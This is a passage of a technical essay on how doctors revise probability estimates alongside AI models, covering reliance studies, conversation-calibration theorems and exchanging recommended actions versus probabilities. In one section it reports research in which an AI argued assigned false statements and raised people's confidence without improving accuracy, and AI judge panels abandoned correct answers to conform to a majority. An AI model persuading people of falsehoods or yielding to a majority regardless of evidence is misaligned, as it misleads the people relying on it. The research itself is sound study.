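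The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probability estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, which would correspond to a weight of advice of about 0.18 if every radiologist had moved the same fraction of the way toward the AI's estimate. But the AI's probabilities didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and fell when the AI was uncertain. Access to the clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced their average error by 4%.

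The regression that fits best assumes that the radiologists ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. It estimates that they put a weight of 0.26 on the AI's evidence and 0.88 on their own. Versions that assume they accounted for the overlap fit much worse.

Radiologists who ignore the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, and for one patient the radiologist's estimate is 0.5 and the AI's is 0.3. Because 0.3 is well above 10%, a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence raises the estimate, to 0.79 at full weight or 0.59 with the weights from the regression. But the AI's estimate is based on the same image and is lower than the radiologist's, which is usually a reason to go down. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that treating the AI's evidence as separate would shift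 the estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, access to the AI increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This breaks the condition, and for part of the range the radiologists' average probability was clearly too high. When the AI's prediction was between 0.2 and 0.6, seeing it raised their average, while a Bayesian with the same information would have lowered it, according to the paper's estimates. A Bayesian's average matches the share of patients who have the abnormality, so the radiologists' average was above that share. It must therefore have been too high in at least one of the cells in this range.

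The study recorded all the data needed for a table of bias by cell, but the "outcome" in that table would be the judgment of five specialists. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, and when one exists, doctors order it mainly for patients they already suspect have the condition. A hospital trying to check calibration in radiology would face the same problem.

The two errors partly offset each other. In the earlier example of a laboratory result that both sides had seen, the true risk was 0.70, and a doctor who counted the result twice at full weight estimated 0.84. With the radiologists' weights, the same doctor would estimate 0.72. Training the doctor to trust the model more, without explaining the overlap, would push the estimate back toward 0.84. The Danish physicians also treated an AI prediction and a signal that merely duplicated it as separate evidence.

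### Reacting when there is nothing to learn

A calibrated estimate shouldn't change in response to a message that contains no information about the case. Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, tested this with a story about thefts in a small town and two suspects. In each of ten rounds, a clue had a 45% chance of pointing to the real thief, a 30% chance of pointing to the other suspect, and a 25% chance of pointing to neither. Participants knew these figures. Assuming equal odds at the start, someone who has seen three more clues against one suspect than against the other should put the probability of that suspect's guilt at 77%, and a clue that points to neither shouldn't change that estimate.

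Participants instead moved their estimates back toward 0.5 after such clues. A statistical model of their answers suggests that they treated an empty clue as informative about 12% of the time. The effect was weaker when the same problem involved coloured balls drawn from urns. It disappeared when the story stayed the same but participants saw a message that the round had no new clue.

Moving an estimate toward 0.5 after an empty clue makes a correct estimate too low if it was above 0.5 and too high if it was below, but it might correct an overconfident one. The exact probability can be computed at every step of this experiment, so Albertazzi and colleagues could distinguish these cases by comparing the answers given after empty clues with the correct values. The finding is a reason to be careful with explanatory text that adds no information beyond the number a clinical model gives.

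Aina and Schneider (2026), in *Weighting Competing Models*, studied what people do when they are unsure how to interpret evidence. They gave participants a signal, two conflicting explanations of how it might have arisen, and the correct conclusion under each. A Bayesian weighs the two conclusions by how well each explanation accounts for the signal, but only 8% of answers followed this rule. The most common response, a third of all answers, was to adopt the explanation that fitted best and disregard the other. In another 18% of answers, participants weighted the two conclusions as if the signal gave no evidence about which explanation was right.

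Choosing the best-fitting explanation can make a person more confident whatever the evidence shows. Suppose half of all patients have a complication, and a monitor shows red or green. Two explanations of how the monitor works are equally likely at the start. In the first, red appears for 90% of patients with the complication and 50% of the others. In the second, red appears for 10% of patients with the complication and 50% of the others. If the monitor shows red, the first explanation fits better and implies a risk of 0.64. If it shows green, the second fits better and also implies 0.64. So a doctor who always adopts the better-fitting explanation estimates a risk of 0.64 for every patient, although the monitor is uninformative given both explanations and the risk is 0.5.

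In half of the cases where Aina and Schneider had a participant's answers to both possible signals, both answers were above the starting probability or both were below it. Such answers can't be calibrated, because calibrated answers, averaged over the signals, must equal the overall rate at which the event occurs. The bias goes up for some people and down for others, so an average across participants could hide it, and it would have to be measured person by person. The experiment used no AI adviser, but a doctor who reads a surprising number from a model also has competing explanations, such as that the model detected something or that it lacked the examination findings.

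### Why some experiments find too much reliance

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number one has just seen and adjust too little. Collins describes an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which a wheel was rigged to stop at 10 or 65 before people estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The group that saw 10 said 25%, and the group that saw 65 said 45%. The wheel carried no information, so the two groups should have given the same answer on average. Because their answers were 20 points apart, at least one group was off by ten or more points.

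A model's prediction, unlike the wheel, is usually informative. Rastogi and colleagues nonetheless described reliance on AI as anchoring in a 2022 study that Collins examines in detail. Online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with an AI prediction to help them. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched this figure. In the first experiment, they reversed some of its predictions in the test cases, which lowered its accuracy to 58%. In the second, its accuracy was about 60%. When the AI was wrong, workers who saw its predictions did worse than workers who didn't.

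Collins objects that believing what the experimenter said, and what the practice cases confirmed, isn't a bias. That is a fair defence of the workers' reasoning, but people who were misled can still fail conversation calibration. Someone who believed the 85% figure and had no other evidence would put the probability of a pass at 0.85 whenever the AI predicted one. If 60% of those students passed, the conditional bias would be 0.25 in the direction of the AI. The study recorded pass-or-fail predictions, not probabilities, so the size of the workers' actual bias is unknown.

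A more general reason for the conflict is that studies of overreliance often look only at the cases where the AI was wrong. In the face experiment, the results fit a pattern in which participants switched to the AI's side in about 30% of disagreements, whether or not it was right. Under that pattern, the advice would have lowered their accuracy from about 49% to 34% on the faces the AI got wrong and raised it from about 66% to 76% on the faces it got right. Someone who looked only at the faces the AI got wrong would conclude that participants relied on it too much, but they would have done better over all the faces by relying on it more.

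The designs also differ in what participants knew about the adviser. The face experiment gave them true information or none, while Rastogi and colleagues overstated the AI's accuracy by about 25 points. The face experiment also required a first estimate, which gives people an answer of their own to defend, whereas the workers in the Rastogi study saw the AI's prediction before answering. Neither study varied this order, so it is uncertain how much of the difference it explains.

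When the model is clearly better than the person, people more often err by adjusting its forecasts too much. Collins reanalysed data from a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people could choose to use a model's forecasts and change them within limits. In one group the changes did not affect accuracy on average, and in another they made the forecasts worse.

### Written recommendations

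A language model usually gives advice as a written plan, which a physician can adopt in part. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 scenarios and could revise them after reading an AI recommendation. The share of plans that followed clinical guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0% after revision. Ratings improved for 25.5% of plans and worsened for 3.0%.

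Physicians relied on the advice most in the cases they knew least about. They kept their original plan in 22.1% of ordinary clinic cases but in only 7.5% of cases that called for a specialist, where adherence doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%. Participants in the face experiment left far more of their estimates unchanged (78.6%), partly because a probability is harder to revise than a plan. Most of the physicians' changes were additions, such as a possible diagnosis, a test or a referral, and a physician can add a test without abandoning the original diagnosis.

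The 3.0% suggests that the advice rarely did visible harm, but it doesn't measure overreliance. Measuring that requires knowing what share of faulty recommendations physicians adopted, and an average that includes many good recommendations can hide a high share. Guideline adherence also doesn't show whether the physicians' beliefs were right. Testing conversation calibration would have required asking physicians for the probability of each main diagnosis after they read the advice, grouping their answers by the AI's recommendation, and comparing them with the patients' actual conditions.

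## How people revise over several rounds and many cases

The theorems also depend on how the doctor replies later in an exchange and on what the doctor learns over many cases. Far fewer experiments have studied either of these than have studied a single recommendation. In most of them, people exchange bets, votes or arguments, and in hardly any do two parties take turns stating probabilities.

### Bets that reveal what others know

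In *Public and Private Information*, McKelvey and Page (1990) gave subjects private information and had them act on it. They then announced a summary of everyone's actions, had the subjects act again, and repeated the process. Perfect Bayesians would eventually pool all their information. The subjects roughly followed the Bayesian prediction, but they learned less from the announcements than Bayesians would have and pooled only part of what they knew. The paper's numerical benchmarks are best read with Hanson's *Correction to McKelvey and Page* (1996).

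*Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012) shows more clearly where the information gets lost. In its experiment, 48 students, in groups of six, bet on whether an urn belonged to Group 1 or Group 2. Each urn had one compartment of red and green balls and another of white and black balls, with the two colours in each compartment in a 3:1 ratio. Group 1 urns were mostly green and mostly white, or mostly red and mostly black. Group 2 urns had the other two combinations. The bets were priced so that it was worthwhile to place about six on a group with a probability of 0.65, so the number of bets indicated the probability a student assigned to that group.

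Each student first saw one private draw from the red and green compartment, which by itself gives no information about the group. Everyone then saw 14 public draws. In half of the sets, these came only from the white and black compartment. Once it is clear that this compartment is mostly black, a Bayesian who drew red gives Group 1 a probability of 0.75 and one who drew green gives it 0.25, so the shared evidence makes their beliefs diverge. After the last draw, the experimenters showed everyone the total bets so far, from which a Bayesian could work out how many students had drawn red. If four of the six had, all six should give Group 1 a probability of 0.9.

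Disagreement remained in 9 of 24 sets. In their final bets, the students weighted their own earlier bets more than twice as heavily as other people's. Most of this extra weight came from about a fifth of the students, who weighted their own bets more than ten times as heavily. These students had also bet lopsidedly after the first draw, when they had no reason to favour either group. The others gave their own bets about 50% more weight, a difference that could be due to chance.

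Some discounting was reasonable, because a fifth of the early bets reflected no real information. But the totals favoured the right group in 21 of 24 sets, and 16 of the 144 final bets still went against the totals. Practice didn't reduce the number of such bets, which rose from two in the first set to five in the second and nine in the third.

In the other half of the sets, the public draws came from both compartments, so the students saw the missing evidence directly, and their disagreement faded as the draws accumulated. They discounted information only when they had to infer it from what other people did. If doctors behave the same way, those who see only a model's number will be swayed less than if they saw the laboratory values behind it.

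### Conversations that raise confidence

The students heard from each other only once per urn. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied longer exchanges in words. Their participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific development and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

In the arm closest to a doctor and a model taking turns, 80 people questioned a single AI over three rounds. The AI argued for the statement the researchers had assigned to it, whether true or false. Participants' accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73. Someone whose estimates were right on average wouldn't have become that much more confident without also becoming more accurate, though the confidence scale isn't strictly a probability.

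Another 92 people read a debate in which two copies of the AI argued for opposite statements. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and their confidence rose by ten points. So people can learn from a multi-round exchange, at least when they also see the case against each claim.

Participants became more confident but no more accurate after discussing the debate with other people. In groups of two to four, 127 participants read a debate and then discussed it for three to ten minutes. During the discussion, seven switched from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, so accuracy stayed at about 62%. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71. If the ratings are read as percentages, participants were about three points overconfident before the discussion and nine points afterwards. Another 105 people held the discussion with two AI models, each assigned to one side. Their confidence also rose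 by five points, and their accuracy rose by three points, which could be chance.

Discussion helps some groups, such as the 35.8% of 400 human groups that improved in the data behind *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026). But the rising confidence suggests that running an exchange until the doctor feels sure is risky.

### When the majority is wrong

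Carro and colleagues also ran the discussions with panels of AI judges, which let them control who was right by prompting each judge to start with a true or a false belief about the topic. For every debate, they built one panel with a correct majority and one with an incorrect majority. The size of the majority therefore carried no information about the answer, and a calibrated judge would have given it no weight.

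The judges still conformed to the majority. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, 25.1% of the judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 53.8% of the minority changed their answer. The next table shows which minority judges changed their answers when no consensus was required.

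| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave up the right answer | Incorrect minority judges who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the panels of identical judges, more judges switched away from the right answer than switched to it, even though correct minority judges had been the more confident ones. The opposite happened in panels that mixed models, and this reversal is statistically clear for panels of seven. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not come from mixing models alone.

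These results come from AI judges with implanted beliefs, and human groups may behave differently. They are still relevant to a hospital that wants to add more models to the exchange. Several copies of one model can form a majority without adding any evidence, and a doctor who treats them as separate opinions would count the same evidence more than once.

### What people expect others to do with evidence

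From round 4 on, a doctor must also judge how the model reacted to the doctor's last number. In *How We Think Others Update Beliefs*, Agranov and Detkova (2025) asked participants to predict how another person would revise a belief about a factual statement. Participants knew the other person's starting belief and how reliable the evidence was, and in some treatments they also saw the evidence itself.

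People mostly predicted well how others would revise their beliefs. They correctly assumed that others, like themselves, react too weakly to evidence. They made their largest errors when the two starting beliefs were extreme and opposed. In those cases, they overestimated how far the other person would move toward their view.

They also gave too little weight to the quality of the evidence when they had to predict its effect on another person's belief without seeing it. Suppose Anne puts a claim at 0.8, Bob puts it at 0.2, and Bob is about to see a test result. If the test is right 75% of the time, a Bayesian Anne expects Bob to end at 0.31 on average. If it is right 90% of the time, she expects 0.52. The participants expected new evidence to bring the other person's belief closer to their own, but their predictions barely changed when the evidence was better.

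All of these predictions were about people. A doctor who expects the same weak reactions from a well-calibrated model would misread it. In Roth's example, the model's estimate moved from 0.2 to 0.34 after the doctor gave 0.4. If the model has used the doctor's number fully, the remaining gap reflects the model's own evidence. A doctor who thinks the model gave that number too little weight will attribute part of the gap to that and move too little in round 4.

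### Learning what an adviser is worth

Feedback could correct such errors over many cases if people use it to revise their opinion of the adviser. Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, tested a simple version of this with 307 participants, who guessed the colour of a ball from a jar in which six or seven of the ten balls were green and the rest blue. A computerised adviser recommended a colour. Half of the advisers were always right, and the rest were right 50% of the time. In each of 15 rounds, participants got a new adviser and used it for two balls.

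The first recommendation is evidence of how good the adviser is. With seven green balls, a recommendation of green should raise the probability that the adviser is perfect from 50% to 58%, and a recommendation of blue should lower it to 38%. About half of the participants didn't revise this probability. They still tended to follow the advice, and when they could buy a second recommendation, their willingness to pay didn't depend on the first. Many instead repeated their purchasing decision from the previous round if their guess in that round had been correct, although the new adviser was unrelated to the old one.

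Whether this breaks conversation calibration depends on how often the adviser changes. Suppose an adviser recommends blue for both balls. A Bayesian puts the probability that the second ball is blue at 0.49, while someone who learned nothing from the first recommendation puts it at 0.56. The second estimate is too high for this adviser, but conversation calibration groups cases only by the latest message, and 56% of all advisers who recommend blue for the second ball are right. The person therefore meets the condition, although their estimates are less accurate than the Bayesian's.

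A hospital that uses one model for years doesn't have this protection. When a useless adviser in the experiment recommends blue, the second ball is blue only 30% of the time. If the model is equally useless, a user who keeps estimating 56% is 26 points too high until something changes their opinion. The participants stated their beliefs about the adviser before they knew the colour of the ball, so the experiment shows that people don't judge advisers by how plausible their advice is. They might learn more from seeing whether the advice was right.

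In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) let people learn from an AI's performance. In a preregistered experiment, 240 participants each completed 30 trials in grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about images. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to keep its accuracy fixed within each task but different between tasks. Participants revised their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes.

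Revising beliefs at half the Bayesian speed more than doubles the number of cases needed to correct an error. Suppose someone starts out believing that the AI is right 70% of the time and gives that belief as much weight as ten observed cases, but the AI's true accuracy is 50%. After ten typical cases, a Bayesian's estimate is 60%, while someone who always takes half the Bayesian step is at about 64%. The Bayesian steps get smaller as evidence accumulates, so the slow learner falls further behind. To reduce the error from 20 points to two, the Bayesian needs 90 cases and the slow learner needs almost 1,000. Thirty trials are too few to show whether people continue at half speed for that long.

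Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. For every ten points higher they rated the AI's accuracy at the end of a task, they rated it three to four points higher at the start of the next. At that rate, two doctors whose ratings of a model differ by 30 points after using it on X-rays would differ by 9 to 12 points when they start using it for surgical risk. At least one of them must then be off by at least 4.5 points. For a doctor who has no other evidence and trusts the model to the extent they think it is accurate, that error alone nearly reaches the five-point limit that the half-the-disagreement test sets when ε is 0.1.

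Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as rational. This is too strict for real systems, since a model that does well on one task may be more likely to do well on another, which would make some carry-over sensible. Carry-over mattered in their experiment because participants decided whether to accept the AI's output mainly by how accurate they believed it was.

People don't learn much from using a model if they never see a score. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), participants tried to predict how a chatbot would behave from its instructions. Their predictions were worse after they had talked to it for ten minutes, but improved when they saw a display of the model's internal activity during the conversation. The study measured predictions of behaviour, such as the chatbot's persona, so it isn't direct evidence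 about accuracy. But a doctor who rarely learns how cases turned out is in a similar position.

### How to test conversation calibration in people

No one seems to have published a direct measurement of conversation calibration in people. Shi and colleagues test its effects only in neural networks and language models, but their maze task could be a template for a human study.

A study of how people revise over several rounds needs cases with a definite outcome and a participant who has evidence the model lacks. For doctors, the cases could be past patients with recorded outcomes, with the examination findings shown only to the doctor. The doctor and the model would take turns giving a probability for at least four rounds, so that the doctor gave at least two, unless they agreed earlier. The researchers would record every probability, along with the round, the participant and the outcome.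 They would also ask a second group of doctors to judge the same patients without the model, instead of asking the first group for an estimate before showing them the model's.

The number of cases needed depends on the question. The figures below assume outcomes that occur about half the time, a 5% risk of a false positive, and an 80% chance of detecting the result if the doctor is unbiased.

| What the study would show | Cases needed |
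|---|---|
| Bias in one cell is below five points, using real outcomes | about 860 in that cell |
| The same, using artificial cases with a known true probability | about 35 in that cell |
| Replies beat the model's last number, when the two differ by 0.1 | about 620 in total |
| The same, when they differ by 0.2 | about 155 in total |

With real outcomes, 20 well-filled cells would require about 17,000 replies in each round. About 350 participants could supply these replies by judging 50 cases each, but pooling the replies would hide biases that run in opposite directions in different people. Artificial cases need far fewer replies because researchers can compare each reply with the exact probability instead of a single random outcome. The figure of 35 assumes that the true probability typically differs from the reply by 0.1 within a cell. But people may treat urns and invented patients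 differently from real cases.

A formula that Shi and colleagues use for distorted messages offers a cheaper check on individuals. It describes a reply as

reply = 0.5 + c(p − 0.5) + λ(v′ − 0.5),

where p is the probability the evidence warrants and v′ is the other side's last number. A doctor with c below 1 is too timid, and one with λ above 0 leans toward whatever the model has just said. With c = 0.8 and λ = 0.2, a doctor who should answer 0.9 to the model's 0.7 says 0.86, and one who should answer 0.5 says 0.54. Researchers can estimate both numbers by predicting outcomes from the reply and the model's last message together. If the last message still helps to predict the outcome once the reply is known, the doctor isn't conversation calibrated. If it doesn't help, the doctor may still have biases that cancel out across cells.

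A hospital should base its decision on the comparison of squared errors on the cases still unresolved in a given round. One doctor can supply enough cases. If the doctor and the model differ by at least 0.1 on 40% of patients in round 2, collecting 620 such cases takes about 1,550 patients, or less than four months at 20 a day. The hospital should run the comparison separately for rounds 2 and 4. If the replies help in round 2 but not in round 4, it can end the exchange after the doctor's first reply. The group without the model guards against copying, because a doctor who copies the model leaves no unresolved cases to compare.

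Showing outcomes after every case to a random half of the participants would also test whether feedback reduces the bias. The participants have to be people, even though language models would be far cheaper to run. The study has to measure, among other things, how readily people come to agree, and the title of *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* indicates that language models agree with each other more than humans do.

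## Exchanging probabilities or exchanging recommended actions

So far the doctor has had to state a probability in every round. Many doctors would find it easier to say "operate" or "wait", especially when they have to weigh several outcomes, such as a complication, an infection and a long hospital stay. Collina and colleagues therefore also analyse an exchange in which each side names only the action it thinks best. This version needs fewer rounds and tolerates more bias, but it can lose information that would have changed the decision.

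### Agreement about actions

The human and the model need a shared utility function, which gives every combination of action and outcome a value between 0 and 1. Suppose an operation is worth 1 if it goes well and 0 if it leads to a complication, and waiting is worth 0.7 either way. If the risk of a complication is p, operating is worth 1 − p on average, so it is better than waiting when p is below 0.3. The outcome can also be a list of d numbers, as long as utility is linear in them. Anyone who maximises expected utility meets this linearity requirement, whatever values they attach to individual outcomes.

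In each round the speaker still forms a prediction, but states only the action that is best if the prediction is right. The two sides reach ε-agreement when each rates the other's recommended action within ε of its own best action. With ε = 0.1, a doctor who puts the risk at 0.35 prefers waiting, worth 0.70, but can accept operating, worth 0.65, while a doctor who puts the risk at 0.45 can't accept operating. Since neither side sees the other's prediction, each must also tell the other whether it accepts the recommended action.

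### Decision-conversation calibration

The matching condition on the human sorts cases by the two latest actions. Let ŷ be the doctor's unstated prediction and y the outcome. The doctor is decision-conversation calibrated if, for every round k in which the doctor speaks and every pair of actions a and a′,

Σ (ŷ − y) = 0,

where the sum runs over the days on which the model named a in round k − 1 and the doctor named a′ in round k. If there are several outcomes, this must hold for each of them. Two actions give four cells per round and three actions give nine, compared with 100 when each side can state ten different probabilities. As before, the formal version allows some error, and a Bayesian with a correct prior satisfies it.

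So the doctor must still have a probability that is right on average, even without having to state it. Naming the right action is not enough. Suppose the model recommends operating, but the doctor privately puts the risk of a complication at 0.60 and recommends waiting. If 35% of such patients have a complication, waiting is better by only 0.05, but the doctor thinks it is better by 0.30. The doctor will keep rejecting a recommendation that is almost as good as waiting.

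A hospital can't tell from a record of actions whether this condition holds. It can only check one consequence, that no other action would have done better over all the cases in a cell. To check the condition itself, the hospital would have to ask the doctor for probabilities after all.

### Why about 100 rounds are enough

Theorem 5.2 of *Tractable Agreement Protocols* states that if both sides are decision-conversation calibrated, up to stated errors, they reach ε-agreement on a 1 − δ fraction of days within

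K ≤ 1/(2εδ − γ(T)) + 1

rounds. The error term γ(T) shrinks as the days accumulate. The 2 in front of εδ appears to be a slip, because the proof adds up gains over every second round and then multiplies by the number of all rounds. Without it, the limit for exactly calibrated parties is 1/(εδ) + 1, in line with the 1/(εδ) in the paper's own introduction. For ε = δ = 0.1 this is 101 rounds, against 1,000 for probabilities.

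The proof tracks the utility of the stated actions rather than squared error, because nobody states a prediction whose error could fall. For example, the model might say "operate" and the doctor "wait" for four patients, with the doctor's unstated risk estimates being 0.45, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.55. The doctor believes that waiting is better by 0.20 on average. Calibration means that two of the four would have a complication, so operating would be worth 0.50 on average and waiting is worth 0.70, which makes the real gain from waiting equal to the gain the doctor believed in. This holds whichever two patients would have the complication, because utility is linear and its average therefore depends only on the average outcome.

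A doctor who rejects the model's action believes that the alternative is better by more than ε. If more than a fraction δ of days stay unresolved, average utility rises by more than εδ in that round, and it can't exceed 1. When the doctor and model exchange probabilities instead, a disagreement of ε reduces squared error by only ε², so the bound for probabilities contains ε² where the bound for actions contains ε.

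This argument depends on the speaker being the one who objects. Under the formal definition, an exchange also continues if only the listener objects, and then the round may gain almost nothing. With two actions, this could roughly double the number of rounds. The hospital can avoid this by ending the exchange as soon as the side whose turn it is can accept the other's last recommendation.

The next table compares the two versions for ε = δ = 0.1, assuming two actions and a utility that changes by at most 0.1 when the risk changes by 0.1.

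| | Probabilities | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds, one outcome | 1,000 | 101 |
| Rounds, five outcomes | 5,000 | 101 |
| Lasting average bias at which the bound fails, one outcome | 0.00033 | 0.01 |
| Days needed, one outcome | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 640,000 |

The last row assumes that the total bias in each cell is at most the square root of the number of cases in it. At 5,000 patients a year, 640,000 days would still take 128 years. But for ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.25, only 25,600 days are needed, which would take about five years and so fit within one doctor's career. The number of outcomes affects the number of days but not the number of rounds, and five outcomes require 25 times as many days.

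A direct calculation again allows larger errors than the theorem does. The doctor's action is better than the model's whenever the doctor's estimate of its advantage is too high by less than the estimate itself. In the example, a doctor who rejects "operate" puts the risk above 0.40, so rejecting it still helps if that estimate is up to ten percentage points too high. Understating the risk does no harm when the doctor still rejects "operate", but in other cases it may lead the doctor to accept a worse action.

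### What ε measures

Part of the saving arises because agreeing on an action is a weaker goal than agreeing on a probability. An ε of 0.1 means ten percentage points of risk for probabilities and a tenth of the utility scale for actions. A model that puts the risk at 0.02 and a doctor who puts it at 0.29 both recommend operating, so they agree at once despite a 27-point gap. In this example, two sides whose predictions are within ten points of each other can always accept each other's actions, but the reverse isn't true.

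The utility scale also has to suit the decision. If it runs from death to full recovery, two reasonable treatments may differ by only 0.01, and with ε = 0.1 each side would accept either. Lowering ε to 0.01 raises the limit to 1,001 rounds, about the same as the limit for exchanging probabilities with ε = 0.1.

### When a recommendation changes what the doctor wants

The theorem assumes that the utility function stays the same. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a decision-maker for whom a mistake is worse if it went against a recommendation, perhaps because it leads to an audit or to blame. Suppose a complication lowers the doctor's utility by an extra 0.5 if the model had recommended waiting. The doctor will then operate against the model's advice only if the risk is below 0.2, instead of 0.3.

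A doctor who puts the risk at 0.25 now says "wait", and the exchange ends in round 2. The model never receives the evidence from the examination that favoured operating. This pressure speeds up agreement, so a hospital that judged the exchange by how quickly it ended would count it as a success.

Stating probabilities only partly removes the pressure to follow a recommendation, since a doctor may read a high risk score as one. McLaughlin and Spiess propose having the algorithm sometimes answer "don't know". The doctor then learns that the case is close and has no recommendation to defy.

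### Two tests and one drug

Shi and colleagues show that recommended actions can leave out information. In a version of their simplest example, a drug is the right treatment unless two tests are both negative. Both are negative for 22% of patients, and each of the other three combinations occurs in 26%. The model has only the first test result, and the doctor has only the second.

If the model's test is positive, the drug is certainly right. If it is negative, the drug is right with probability 0.26/0.48, or 0.54. The model recommends the drug in both cases, so the doctor learns nothing about the first test. By the same reasoning, the doctor recommends the drug whatever the second test shows. They always agree in round 2, and 22% of patients get the wrong treatment, although the two tests together would have identified all of them. Both sides are decision-conversation calibrated, so the theorem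 holds.

If the model had output a probability, it would have been either 1 or 0.54. The doctor could have inferred from it whether the first test was positive, and so known the right treatment.

### Three facts and two treatments

A longer exchange may not recover the loss. In the earlier chained-parity task, the model knows the first and third of three facts and the doctor knows the second. The probability is now the chance that treatment A is right and treatment B is wrong. The weights are still 0.20 for the first fact, 0.15 for the product of the first two and 0.10 for the product of all three.

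The table covers the cases where the first fact is +1. If it is −1, every probability p becomes 1 − p and the treatments swap places.

| Second fact | Third fact | Probabilities in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Better treatment | Treatment named in every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 | A | A |
| +1 | −1 | 0.70, 0.85, 0.75 | A | A |
| −1 | +1 | 0.70, 0.55, 0.45 | B | A |
| −1 | −1 | 0.70, 0.55, 0.65 | A | A |

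When the doctor and the model exchange probabilities, each round again passes on one new fact. The doctor's probability, 0.85 or 0.55, reveals the second fact, which the model needs in order to use the third.

When they exchange actions, the model starts by naming A. The doctor's own probability is 0.85 or 0.55, both above one half, so the doctor names A either way and the model learns nothing about the second fact. Without that fact, the third is useless, because the model can't tell whether the product of all three is +1 or −1. The model therefore stays at 0.70 and names A again in every later round. Shi and colleagues prove that this happens in a chain of any length if the first weight is larger than the second. Neural networks they trained to exchange actions stalled in the same way.

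When the two sides exchange actions, they choose the treatment less likely to be right in a quarter of cases, but these are close calls. Where they choose A and should have chosen B, B is right with probability 0.55 and A with probability 0.45. Averaged over all patients, exchanging actions leads to the right treatment 70% of the time and exchanging probabilities 72.5%, a loss of 2.5 percentage points. With weights of 0.17, 0.16 and 0.15 the loss is seven points, and in the example with two tests it was 22.

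The stall also depends on each side always naming its best action. JafariNodeh, Ajorlou and Jadbabaie (2024), in *Belief Samples Are All You Need For Social Learning*, study people in a network who keep receiving new private evidence and share only actions drawn at random from their beliefs. They prove that everyone's beliefs still converge to the truth. If doctors in the task above chose their replies this way, a doctor at 0.55 would name A 55% of the time and a doctor at 0.85 would name it 85% of the time. The model would need around 20 replies to tell the two apart with an error rate of about 5%. The doctor at 0.55 would also recommend the treatment they think is worse 45% of the time, which few patients would want.

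### Numbers can be misread

Probabilities carry more information than recommended actions only if the listener interprets them correctly. Suppose a doctor states probabilities only half as far from 0.5 as the evidence warrants, saying 0.675 instead of 0.85 and 0.525 instead of 0.55. A model designed for replies of exactly 0.55 or 0.85, which rounds any other number to the closer of the two, will treat both replies as 0.55.

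The model will then infer that the second fact is −1 for every patient in the table. When the second and third facts are both +1, its probability for A is 0.45, so it chooses B, although A is right with probability 0.95. This gives the right treatment in only half of all cases, 20 percentage points fewer than exchanging actions does. The doctor's timidity wouldn't have affected an exchange of actions, because probabilities of 0.675 and 0.525 both lead to recommending A.

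Only a fairly strong distortion does this. With these weights, the model misreads the doctor only if the stated numbers are less than about 57% as far from 0.5 as they should be. A model that had learned from earlier cases what this doctor's 0.675 means would not misread it. Similarly, in the maze experiments, language models' raw probabilities were often no more useful than actions until Shi and colleagues recalibrated them.

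### Choosing the message

Messages need to differ when the beliefs behind them should lead the other side to different decisions. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of how people learn from each other's choices, makes the same point about coarse sets of actions, and adds that coarseness matters much less when people choose their actions to inform others. A recommendation from a long list of possible treatments and tests may therefore work nearly as well as a probability, while a choice between only "operate" and "wait" may not. With many outcomes, exchanging actions may also be the only practical choice because, as Collina and colleagues point out in *Collaborative Prediction*, the number of possible predictions grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Five outcomes with ten possible values each give 100,000 possible messages.

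The theorem still applies if the model states its probability along with its action while the doctor names only an action. Sharing the model's probability would solve the problem with the two tests, because the doctor would learn the result of the first one. It wouldn't help with the three facts, where the model lacks something only the doctor knows. There the doctor would have to add a rough grade, such as "A, clearly" at 0.85 and "A, narrowly" at 0.55.

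A hospital can test whether it is worth asking doctors to grade their recommendations "clearly" or "narrowly". Doctors would grade every recommendation for a trial period, and the hospital would compare outcomes between the two grades in cases where the doctor and the model recommended the same action. If action A were right in 85% of the "clearly" cases and 55% of the "narrowly" cases, about 35 cases of each would usually be enough to show the difference. Such a difference would mean that the grade gives the model information it could use and would not get from the recommended action alone.

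## When agreement brings a better decision

A long exchange between conversation-calibrated parties leads to predictions that are better, on average, than either side's first, but it can still leave much of their information unused. Even perfect Bayesian reasoning doesn't guarantee information aggregation, a stronger result in which the prediction is as good as one made from both sides' pooled information.

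### How perfect Bayesians can agree on 0.5

Suppose the model's data show whether a patient carries a gene variant, and the examination shows whether the patient has a certain sign. Half of all patients have the variant and half have the sign, independently of each other. The operation goes wrong exactly when a patient has one without the other.

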